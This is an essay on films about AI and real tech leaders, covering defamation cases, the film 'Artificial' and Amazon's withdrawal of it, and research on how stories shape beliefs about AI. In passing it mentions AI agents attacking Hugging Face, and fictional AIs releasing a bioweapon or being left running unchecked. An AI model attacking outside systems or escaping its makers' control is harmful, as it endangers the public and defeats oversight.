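*Youssoupoff v. MGM* (1934) was an English case about the film *Rasputin and the Empress*, in which a Prince Chegodieff kills the monk Rasputin, who has seduced or raped the prince's fiancée, Princess Natasha. Both names were invented, but Prince Felix Youssoupoff was famous for helping to kill Rasputin and had written a book about it. His wife, Irina, sued, arguing that viewers would take Natasha for her. A jury awarded her £25,000, a huge sum at the time, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. The judges held that the jury was entitled to identify her with Natasha despite the different name. They also held that a film with sound could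 be libel, the more serious form of defamation, and that a false claim that a woman had been raped could defame her, even though it didn't blame her, because people might shun her. MGM had hurt its own case by announcing at the start of the film that some of the characters were still alive. Historians often trace the familiar notice that all characters are fictitious to this case.

In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeal court considered whether a character in a novel was identifiable as a real person. Paul Bindrim was a psychologist who ran group therapy in the nude. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended after promising in writing not to write about it, then published *Touching*, in which a Dr. Simon Herford runs similar sessions and treats his patients crudely. Herford is a psychiatrist with long white hair and side whiskers, while Bindrim was clean-shaven with short hair.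 The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim, and held that these changes weren't enough to prevent it. Several people who knew the sessions testified that they had recognized Bindrim in the character.

Bindrim also had to prove *actual malice*, as public figures must in the United States. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The court held that Mitchell must have known her statements were false, because she had been in the room. A dissenting judge objected that this condemned a novel for being fiction, since every novelist knows that the invented parts are untrue. He had a point, because on the majority's reasoning, a writer who disguises a real person by changing his behaviour may only add to the false statements about him.

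*De Havilland v. FX* (2018) had the opposite outcome. The television series *Feud* showed the actress Olivia de Havilland, under her own name, giving an interview that never took place and calling her sister a "bitch". De Havilland, who was 101, sued over the use of her identity and for *false light*, a claim close to defamation that covers misleading portrayals. A California appeal court threw the case out. It held that filmmakers don't need a real person's permission to portray her, that a reasonable viewer wouldn't find this portrait highly offensive, and that she hadn't shown actual malice. The court thought "bitch" was close enough to "dragon lady", which de Havilland had called her sister in real life.

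The two defendants who changed the names lost, and the one who kept the real name won. The cases come from different countries and decades, and *Feud* was mostly kind to de Havilland, so they don't show that using real names is safer. But a court will care more about what a story accuses someone of than whether it uses their real name.

Even so, a stand-in has some value, because a chief executive who sues over one must argue in public that the villain is obviously him. An absurd plot also helps, since nobody will take the attempted murder in *Mountainhead* for a report of a real event. The legal risk is greater in believable scenes, such as a founder hiding a bad test result from his board, and a realistic film depends on scenes like that. England has no general actual-malice rule, and a defendant there who relies on truth has to prove it, so a film that sells worldwide can't plan only for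 American courts.

A powerful man may have more effective ways to fight a film about him than a lawsuit. The newspaper owner in *Citizen Kane* (1941) has an invented name, but much of his life is taken from William Randolph Hearst's. Hearst kept the film out of his newspapers. Louis B. Mayer, who ran MGM, offered the rival studio behind the film about $800,000 to destroy it. The studio refused, but many cinemas wouldn't show the film. Today the subject of a film may be a business partner of the company that paid for it.

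### *Artificial* and its real names

Guadagnino's *Artificial* uses real names, giving up whatever protection stand-ins offer. Simon Rich's script begins in 2003, when Ilya Sutskever (Yura Borisov) goes to Toronto to study neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton. It ends in November 2023, when Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, persuades the board to fire Sam Altman (Andrew Garfield), who returns within five days. Ike Barinholtz plays Musk. The film had its world premiere at Alice Tully Hall on October 5, 2026, the date announced in *New York Film Festival Adds World Premieres of Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial'* (Green, 2026). It will open in a few American cinemas on December 25, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon's Decision*, and more widely on January 8, 2027, according to The Indian Express (2026).

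Key4biz's *"Artificial", il film di Guadagnino sui rischi dell'AI* reports that the film's writers worked with a group of researchers and took much of the dialogue from things people had really said. This was a sensible precaution, because real quotations are hard to sue over and hard for a sceptical viewer to dismiss. When the designers couldn't use an original location, they rebuilt it from photographs and the accounts of people who knew it. Guadagnino never sought a meeting with Altman, because he wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. Some of the people portrayed in the film approached him indirectly, he says in Outlook India's *Luca Guadagnino Unfazed by Potential Sam Altman Backlash Over Artificial*, "but we didn't engage".

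Altman doesn't expect the film to be accurate, apart from Garfield's imitation of his walk. TheWrap reports that he objected in particular to a moment in the trailer when his character enters an underground bunker lined with guns. But he told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster, so the bunker may exaggerate something he said, much like the insult in the de Havilland case.

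### Why did Amazon drop it?

Amazon MGM Studios paid for *Artificial* but gave it up in June 2026, when the film was nearly finished and had cost about $40 million. In February, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The studio's only public explanation, quoted in TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, was that the film would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". TheWrap adds that if the investment was the reason, no studio had abandoned a nearly complete film for such a reason before.

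The case for a connection rests on timing and the lack of a better explanation. According to a Variety report summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman movie 'Artificial' was almost finished*, test audiences liked the film, and Amazon knew the script before Guadagnino joined. The subject therefore can't have come as a surprise. A studio that merely disliked a finished film could have released it quietly on its own streaming service instead of prompting questions across the industry.

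But the film had also changed. Puck reported that the final version was darker than the script and that Mike Hopkins, who runs Amazon MGM, decided to drop it after watching it. Vulture reported reshoots and an overspent budget, according to *'Artificial'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Between approving the film and dropping it, Amazon acquired a stake in OpenAI and saw a harsher portrait of OpenAI's chief executive than it had expected. These two explanations fit together, since a harsh portrait matters more to a company with $50 billion at stake.

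Altman denies any part in the decision and says he never spoke to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, about it. Guadagnino's only comment at the time, in ANI's *Guadagnino's OpenAI Film 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon* (2026), was that such "industrial policies" were "certainly not new". He compared the case to a miniseries about Ronald Reagan that CBS dropped in 2003. My Big Plunge's *Neon Acquires Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI Drama 'Artificial' After Amazon MGM Exit* reports that Amazon has denied any connection with the OpenAI deal, but does not quote a denial. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, gives the business ties as the reason but cites no source. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for the withdrawal, or that Hopkins had instructions from superiors.

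The independent distributor Neon bought the film before the end of June. The Associated Press's *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (2026) describes a bidding process and says Neon wouldn't disclose the price. Exame reports that Neon paid nothing upfront and that Netflix, A24 and Focus Features had looked at the film and turned it down. If so, Amazon's doubts weren't unusual, though the other companies may have been wary of the subject too.

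*Artificial* would have been easier for Amazon to keep if it had used invented names. Critics would still have recognised Altman, but the studio could have called the film a satire on the whole industry. Anyone who hopes to make a blockbuster about AI risk could face the same problem, because several of the companies that can afford one are also building or financing AI.

### Films that technology companies pay for

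Technology companies can also commission films they prefer. In 2025 Google and Range Media Partners, a Hollywood management and production company, announced AI on Screen, a program to fund short films about people and AI, some of which may become features. Google wanted less nightmarish stories than the usual ones. In the first, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton plays a man who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother. Another, *Lucid*, is about a couple who use a device to share a dream.

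Google's sponsorship is open, and the Future of Life Institute does much the same from the other side when it pays for films about superintelligence. Google influences the films through the choice of subject. It isn't asking anyone to say that AI is harmless, and a film about a hologram of one's mother could still be upsetting. But a film about grief is unlikely to address who owns the hologram or what its maker does with the conversation afterwards. *Ex Machina* raises those questions about BlueBook, and Google would probably not pay for the scene with the phones.

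### What a recognisable leader does to the story

The strongest argument for using real names is about responsibility. In TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review*, the critic says the film turns a vague fear of doomsday into something "more tangible and, therefore, more terrifying", partly because the people it portrays are alive today. Real people can also respond to questions. Vanity Fair could ask Altman about *Artificial*, but nobody can ask Galvanic's managers why they left Sable running all night, because they are fictional.

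But a recognisable leader invites the audience to judge his character. According to the American magazine Mother Jones, the trailer's question is whether Altman can be trusted with AI. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) argues that the whole point of the film's case against AI is that the danger comes from the moral failures of the people who made the technology. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* takes the film's lesson to be that good intentions are no match for greed and ego. If the problem is the character of the people in charge, the remedy is a better chief executive.

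The story also offers competition as an explanation. In the trailer, as The Indian Express describes it, colleagues warn that they are moving too fast, and the Altman character replies that Musk would get to AGI much faster. This sounds like an excuse, because he has already said that he doesn't mind lying for a greater purpose. But an honest person in his job would have the same rivals and find the argument just as hard to answer.

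Viewers can draw either lesson from the five days in November 2023. OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman, then gave way when nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Some viewers will see a manipulative man getting his job back, while others will see that a nonprofit board can't control a company once the staff and the money are against it, which would be just as worrying if Altman were trustworthy. Guadagnino seems to want viewers to draw the second lesson as well. His consultant was the journalist Karen Hao, who reads OpenAI's history as a story about power concentrated in a small elite, according to Key4biz. But a close-up of Garfield being charming makes the first lesson much easier to see.

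The week the trailer appeared, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a 200-year-old mathematical problem in 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, said the company had rushed to do it after learning that he and an Anthropic employee were making progress. OpenAI acknowledged that rumours had prompted the attempt, but said it hadn't known about the Anthropic connection until later. Mother Jones concluded that the effort was about competition. This real episode is less dramatic than the bunker scene, but it explains more about why AI companies hurry, and it doesn't require a villain.

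Films focused on a few remarkable people long before *Artificial*. For *Who makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 1,400 films from 1920 to 2020 and selected the 142 most influential ones featuring AI. In these they found 116 characters who work on AI professionally, 92% of them men. The women were eight scientists and one chief executive, and the first didn't appear until 1997, in the comedy *Austin Powers*. The study is about gender and doesn't measure what audiences learn, but its count of fewer than one such character per film fits Timothy B. Lee's complaint about the lone genius. Using real names helps a little with the gender problem, since Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, is a major character in *Artificial*. It helps less with the lone genius problem, because the people audiences can recognise are the famous ones.

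The way films portray these people has changed. The historian Joe Street says in Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026) that films about technology bosses went from "young and quirky" in the 2010s to "dark and consequential". The earlier films weren't always flattering, though. When his daughter asks why he denied being her father, the hero of *Steve Jobs* (2015) replies "I'm poorly made", a line that The New Republic's *Hollywood's Tortured Tech Gurus* treats as typical of its kind. Fakti.bg's *How tech billionaires have become Hollywoods new villains* describes a longer shift in who the villains are, from faceless companies such as Cyberdyne to individual entrepreneurs, often under their real names.

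In *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, Waxman counts six such films and series within a few months of late 2026. Besides Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, their subjects include Elizabeth Holmes, whose company sold blood tests that didn't work, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Waxman suspects, as audiences may too, that Hollywood is partly taking revenge on an industry that has bought or outgrown much of it. According to the summary of Chow's November 2026 TIME article, *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, the films could harm the tech industry's AI ambitions or "backfire spectacularly" on Hollywood.

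Grouping Altman with Holmes and Bankman-Fried makes the danger of AI look like fraud. Theranos stopped selling bad blood tests when it closed, but closing an AI company might not stop a misaligned model. Misalignment also doesn't depend on anyone lying, since a company run by scrupulous people could still train a model whose goals it had misjudged. Galvanic, the company that makes Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't run by crooks, so it illustrates this problem better than a more entertaining villain would.

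Stories without a recognisable leader have the opposite weakness. *AI 2027* gives its big decision to a committee, so an angry reader has nobody in particular to blame. The CBS series *Cupertino* falls in between. In one plot, according to Fakti.bg, a mysterious informant insists that a company resembling Anthropic should put more restrictions on its most powerful model. The company is recognisable, but the dispute is about a rule that would matter whoever was in charge.

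A film about Altman could make the same point without inventing anything. Over five days in November 2023, OpenAI had two interim chief executives, first Murati and then Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. A screenwriter could show each of them at the same desk, facing the same rivals and the same message from Microsoft.

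## What studies find about fiction and beliefs about AI

Psychologists have studied for decades how stories change beliefs, but few of them have used stories about AI. A film that showed OpenAI's two interim chief executives at the same desk might persuade viewers that the pressure on AI companies doesn't depend on who runs them, or it might not change their views at all.

### Getting lost in a story

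Researchers explain much of a story's influence by *narrative transportation*, or absorption in the story. A transported reader pictures the scenes, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments with the story "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The most absorbed readers were the most likely to hold beliefs that fit the story, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fiction made little difference. When Green and Brock asked readers to circle passages that seemed false, the absorbed readers circled fewer.

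Absorption in a story may therefore make it more persuasive partly by leaving people less attention for objections. That would help anyone writing about superintelligence, because most viewers already think somebody would just turn it off. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of producing it, so some readers may have found the story more gripping because they already feared psychiatric patients.

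*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016), a meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, combines the results of many studies to estimate the average persuasive effect of stories. Across 37 studies with about 7,400 people, the correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit the story was 0.17. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies had measured behaviour.

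A correlation of 0.17 is small. If one person is picked at random from those who got the story and one from those who didn't, the one who got the story will hold the belief closer to the story's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An effect of that size might be very welcome to a campaigner with an audience of 50 million, but one film is unlikely to change the beliefs of most people who see it.

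Stories aren't always more persuasive than plain information, either. In a meta-analysis of health messages, Simone Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had the stronger effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the stronger effect on intentions. This is a slight problem for the LessWrong proposal to use a film to change what people believe about AI. Its supporters could answer that hardly anyone outside a small circle will sit through the statistics, and experiments can't test this claim if they pay people to read assigned material.

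### What a robot film does

In an experiment reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole feature film, either *Robot & Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and his robot carer, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man with a time machine. Both are quiet, near-future films of about an hour and a half, and the students found them equally absorbing.

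The students who watched *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea afterwards of what a humanlike robot could do for old people. They scored a point higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was almost as large two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 of a point more willing to use such a robot themselves, and with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.65.

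Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film indirectly affected students' willingness to use a robot. They propose that it gave students a clearer idea of robots, which made robots seem to fit their principles and so made them more willing to use one. The figures are consistent with this, but the researchers controlled only which film people saw. The later steps are therefore correlations, and a student who liked robots from the start could score highly on clarity, fit and willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also give people reasons to dislike it, which might explain why the overall effect was close to zero.

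The sample was also very small. With 56 people, the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the average size that Braddock and Dillard found. Finding no effect on willingness is therefore weak evidence that films don't change what people want. The effect on understanding was large enough to detect even with so few people.

A film warning about AI could well have the same mixed result. Viewers might learn what misalignment is and still remember it two weeks later, but not become more supportive of regulating AI companies. Appel and colleagues say that a film in which technology punishes human arrogance might have had more negative effects than the gentle film they used.

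In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. The story again made the machine more appealing, probably because a story usually gives a robot something to do and somebody to do it for. Writers who want the audience to fear a machine may therefore find that telling a story about it makes this harder.

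### Do "killer robots" frighten people?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. Both sides assume that the phrase affects public opinion. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe testing this assumption in a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether people read the phrase "killer robots", and asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half got the questions about films first, so that they would have the Terminator in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

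Neither change made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Most people disliked the weapons anyway, and the reasons they gave were moral and tactical, with films seldom mentioned. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and even more strongly if the questions about films came first.

Carpenter and Young couldn't control how much science fiction people had watched over their lives, so the first part of that result is only a correlation. The second part is better evidence because they randomized the order of the questions, though it comes from a small group within the sample. It suggests that a reminder of *The Terminator* affects people who have watched a lot of science fiction.

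But a list of film titles exposes people to very little fiction, and most Americans had already seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 poll in which only 19% said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Any experiment on AI fiction has this problem, because researchers can measure the effect of one more story but can't find many people who have never encountered the idea.

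### Testing warnings without a story

Other studies test the message that AI might kill everyone, presented without a plot or characters. Critics often say this message distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake videos. Almost all the experts interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality.

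Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

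Reading a few headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the effect was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

The evidence that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms was inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which is effectively zero. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

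Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how significant each outcome would be if it happened. Catastrophic outcomes were rated about the same as biased algorithms and lost jobs, which is stranger than Hoes and Gilardi make it sound. Participants may have rated everything highly, or they may have read "existential risk" in the questionnaire without picturing what it refers to. If the second explanation is right, a film could help people picture it in a way that headlines can't.

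*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper by advocates, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. The advocates tested messages on 1,063 people and found that AI's effects on jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because a headline can make people slightly more worried about extinction without making them want to act.

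The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first part relies on *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defend the beliefs they already have. That theory is in some doubt because a large multi-laboratory replication failed to reproduce one of its classic results. The third part relies on the *self-reference effect*, which is mainly a finding about memory, that people remember a word better after deciding whether it describes them. This is weak support for the claim that they will ignore an unfamiliar catastrophe.

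The paper also cites internet searches. Those for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of open letters and summits, and those for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. The reports seem likely to have caused the rise in searches, though timing alone can't show this. They were true stories about a particular teenager and his family. So the advocates' evidence may count more against presenting extinction without particular people than against extinction as a subject.

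### What surveys of viewers can show

Surveys include more people than film experiments and cover years of viewing instead of one evening. But they can't show whether films change beliefs or people choose films that match the beliefs they already hold.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. When asked what AI could do, 624 ticked "replace human jobs" and 228 ticked "take over the world". More than half called the AI in *Black Mirror* and *Her* realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

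Nader and colleagues did find a connection with perceived realism. They report that people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe it could take over the world. The counts they print make this less impressive. Of the 455 people who found AI on screen realistic, 108 expected that AI could take over, which is 24%. Of the 175 who found it unrealistic, 33 did, which is 19%. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups of that size. (The paper gives a much stronger significance level, perhaps because the test also included people with no opinion.)

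The gap was much wider on whether people thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI. Among those who found AI on screen realistic and had a view either way, 42% thought they could, compared with 15% of those who found it unrealistic. Films like *Her* may have given them the idea, but people who could imagine falling for a machine would also find *Her* more realistic, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

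Science fiction fans can also be more enthusiastic than others about a technology that the genre often shows going wrong. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing two technologies that don't exist, copying a human mind into a computer and making other planets habitable. Yet some of the best-known stories about copied minds are horrifying, such as an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps the copies as slaves.

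One explanation is that even a frightening story makes a technology look possible and exciting. Another is that people who love technology watch more science fiction and put up with the horror. Viewers who said they felt immersed in the genre were more likely to expect both technologies to arrive, which seems to favour transportation into the story as the cause. But people who rarely watched science fiction automatically scored zero for immersion, so the measure partly repeats how much they watched. Following science news was also linked with support for the technologies, at least as strongly as watching science fiction was, and transportation is unlikely to explain that link.

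The word "predicts" can mislead readers when researchers write that watching fiction about AI "predicts" attitudes toward it. In statistics, this means only that the two go together after allowing for factors such as age and education, but newspapers tend to report that watching causes the attitudes.

### Why catastrophe is easier to imagine

A story might also influence people by giving them images to think with, whether or not they believe it. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied or worked in technology. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and then to say separately what they expected to happen.

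Students in Vicsek and Pinter's study easily described bad futures with AI, often by citing a film. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague, such as better healthcare, or something like a robot vacuum cleaner for everybody that could also cook. Vicsek and Pinter call this the *AI futures imagination gap* and attribute it to a shortage of stories, since the students could borrow a whole plot for a catastrophe but almost nothing for a good future.

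Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up anyway. One said he hadn't seen *The Terminator* "and even I am influenced by it". Science fiction mostly influenced what the students could picture, because hardly any of them took the films as forecasts. They typically thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and would come true in 100 or 200 years, if at all.

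That last finding should worry anyone planning a warning film, because the students could easily imagine a machine uprising but put it so far in the future that they felt no need to act. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, which is Emilia Javorsky's old complaint about *The Terminator*. A few students had reacted against the gloomy stories and become more favourable to AI. A story set next year might make the danger seem closer, or the students might treat it as equally remote.

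Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Those who had used ChatGPT talked about misinformation and jobs. Some thought the technology showed how exaggerated the films were, while others thought it made them more believable. The interviews ended in February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the next group of students might expect an AI catastrophe in less than 100 years.

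Vicsek and Pinter say that their sixty students, all from one city, can't represent the public. Their explanation for the gap is also less certain than the gap itself. One student suggested that a future in which everyone is happy has less drama. If so, the gap would cause the shortage of hopeful stories as much as result from it, and contests for hopeful fiction, like those Javorsky's institute runs, would have difficulty closing the gap. Suzy Shepherd's remark that pictures of happy futures do almost nothing for her is consistent with the student's suggestion.

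A British survey found a similar imbalance in people's feelings about AI. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal showed more than 1,000 adults short descriptions of four hopes about AI and four matching fears. The hope of a life without work, for example, was paired with the fear of becoming useless, and the hope of power over enemies with the fear of a robot uprising. People were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, the hope that AI would make life easier and the hope that it would make life longer. "Ease" was also by far the most common theme in the Budapest students' good futures.

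*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the survey by Cave and his colleagues also felt powerless over AI and saw governments and companies as directing it. A quarter thought of AI mainly as robots. The survey measured reactions to ideas common in fiction, not the effect of any particular story, so it can't show where the anxiety came from.

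In their own survey, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Perceived risks and benefits accounted for almost all the variation in value between predictions, and likelihood had no significant connection with it. People can apparently think a development bad without thinking it likely, and the reverse. A film that convinces an audience that something could happen may therefore not convince them that it would be bad.

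### Fear and something to do about it

Most warnings about AI are *fear appeals*, messages that try to change what people do by frightening them. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students a booklet about tetanus. A more frightening version of the booklet changed attitudes but did not get more students vaccinated. More students were vaccinated when they also received a campus map with the health centre marked and a request to plan when to go. About 28% of these students had the injection, compared with 3% of those who got only the booklet. The map and request had no effect on students who received no frightening material, so some fear seems to have been necessary.

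Kim Witte later built a theory around results like these. In her theory, people first judge whether a danger is serious and could affect them. If so, they ask whether anything would prevent it (*response efficacy*) and whether they could do that thing (*self-efficacy*). They act if both answers are yes; otherwise they deal with the fear instead of the danger, by changing the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear worked best alongside a strong sense that people could do something, and produced the most defensiveness without it.

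A larger meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), *Appealing to Fear*, covered 127 papers and about 27,000 people. Fear appeals that included advice on what to do had about twice the effect of those that didn't, though the latter still had a small effect. The researchers found no conditions in which fear made matters worse. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues reviewed only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy, and concluded that threats change behaviour only when people feel able to respond. There were few such experiments, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Both reviews support telling people what they can do about the threat.

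A film that ends with everyone dead usually leaves out what viewers could do to prevent it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases its biological weapon years after anyone could have stopped it, and a reader who accepts every step has no obvious next move. The other ending shows that a different decision could have helped, but a committee of about ten people makes that decision. This gives the reader response efficacy (the belief that an action would work) without self-efficacy (the belief that they could take it themselves). The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same problem, because its instruction not to build it is clear but very few of the book's buyers were going to build it.

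*Terminator 2* gives terrible advice, but it does much better by this standard because a mother, a boy and a robot prevent a war by blowing up an office.

A bleak ending can still be useful. *Colossus* ends in defeat, but viewers can identify the scene where they would have refused to connect the two machines. A warning film could do this deliberately by showing an ordinary person who had a real chance to object but didn't, such as a legislator who skipped a vote or an engineer who signed off on a test. The audience would leave frightened, but with some idea of what to watch for. Shepherd's plan to make prevention exciting is a more cheerful way to do the same thing.

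All of this assumes that findings about tetanus carry over to AI, and they may not. An injection takes an hour, protects the person who has it and works. Nobody can individually protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence, and a letter to a legislator has only a tiny chance of making a difference, so the British respondents who felt powerless had reason to. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for one-time actions than for repeated ones, which is a reason to ask for one phone call instead of ongoing vigilance. But the audience has to believe that the call matters, and a line of text before the credits probably won't convince them.

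### An experiment on the four choices

None of these studies isolated the effect of pacing, growth, setting or stand-ins in a story about AI, so advice to a screenwriter on any of these elements is extrapolation.

Of these features, setting has come closest to being tested. David Rapp and colleagues (2014), as described by Appel and colleagues, put the same information into stories with ordinary or fantastic settings. Readers later used information from both kinds of story to answer questions about the real world, but less often when it came from a fantastic one. This supports setting an AI story somewhere familiar. The study tested isolated pieces of information, though, not whether readers find a whole catastrophe plausible.

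Psychologists have shown which ways of presenting growing numbers help people guess the next one, but they used epidemics and lists of figures rather than fiction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* asserts that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to the public because people can't grasp exponential growth intuitively. That is a reasonable guess, and an experiment could check it by giving one group a version that explains the growth better. The "killer robots" experiment is partly relevant to stand-ins because it changed only a name, but the name was that of a weapon. There is no comparable research on pacing.

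Researchers could test all four choices together by giving each one two forms and making a version of one short film for every combination, 16 in all.

| Choice | One form | Other form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacing | The catastrophe appears in the first minute, then the story goes back | The same footage appears only at the end |
| Growth | A character says the system is "learning fast" | The character says it doubles every four months, and what it will do by Christmas |
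| Setting | Captions and props for next year | Captions and props for thirty years from now |
| Stand-ins | The company is OpenAI | The company is OpenBrain |

Computers would assign viewers to versions at random. This design would need fewer viewers than four separate experiments because every viewer would help answer all four questions. For example, half the viewers would see a version set next year and half would see one set in the distant future, and the other three choices would balance out between the halves.

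The effects would probably be small, because the comparison is between two versions of a story rather than between a story and no story. If changing one choice shifted beliefs by a tenth of a standard deviation, someone who saw the more persuasive version would outscore someone who saw the less persuasive one about 53 times in 100. A study would need roughly 3,100 people, or just under 200 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many. Testing whether the effect of one choice depends on another, such as whether real names help only in a story set next year, would take about 12,500 people for an effect of the same size.

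Researchers should ask viewers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and when it might come, but viewers of a film set next year may simply repeat its date. The study should therefore also ask about things the film never mentions, such as whether viewers support a particular law. Asking whether the danger would remain under a different chief executive would show whether the use of real names makes viewers take the film as a complaint about Sam Altman rather than a warning about AI. Because it is easy to tick a box marked "very concerned", researchers could also offer viewers the chance to give part of their payment for the study to a group that campaigns on AI. They should ask everything again a month later.

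Researchers would also need to check that each change did what they intended. If viewers who get the doubling line are no better than the others at estimating what the machine will do in a year, a null result wouldn't show whether conveying growth matters. If nobody recognises the company OpenBrain represents, it isn't working as a stand-in. A third of the sample might recognise it and find it funny, which would be useful to know before anyone spends $40 million.

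Moving the catastrophe changes when viewers learn of it, but it doesn't test whether they would sit through a slow first hour. For that, researchers would need a full-length film and viewers who are free to leave. They would also have to question the people who left, because otherwise the results would exclude viewers who were bored and make the slow version look more persuasive than it is. Half the viewers would watch an invented scene about a real company, so the researchers would also have to consult a lawyer beforehand and tell those viewers afterwards which parts were false.

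Results from a single film could also mislead, since they might come from one good actor. Three or four scripts, each in all 16 versions, would show whether a result holds beyond one story. Filming two last scenes for each script would cost little more. Everybody is dead in both, but in one the audience has also seen who could have prevented it, and how.

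## Films credited with changing policy

A film's effect could be too small to notice in most viewers and still matter a lot if one of them is the president of the United States. People who want to fund a film about AI have some famous examples of this, but the claims made for them vary widely in strength. The strongest claim is that a film *changed a belief*, convincing someone that a danger they had thought imaginary was real. A weaker claim is that it *drew attention* to a danger the person already believed in but had not acted on. The weakest is that it gave *advocates an occasion* to speak, because a newspaper that would not otherwise run an essay on a remote danger may run one the week a film about it comes out.

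### Nuclear war in Kansas

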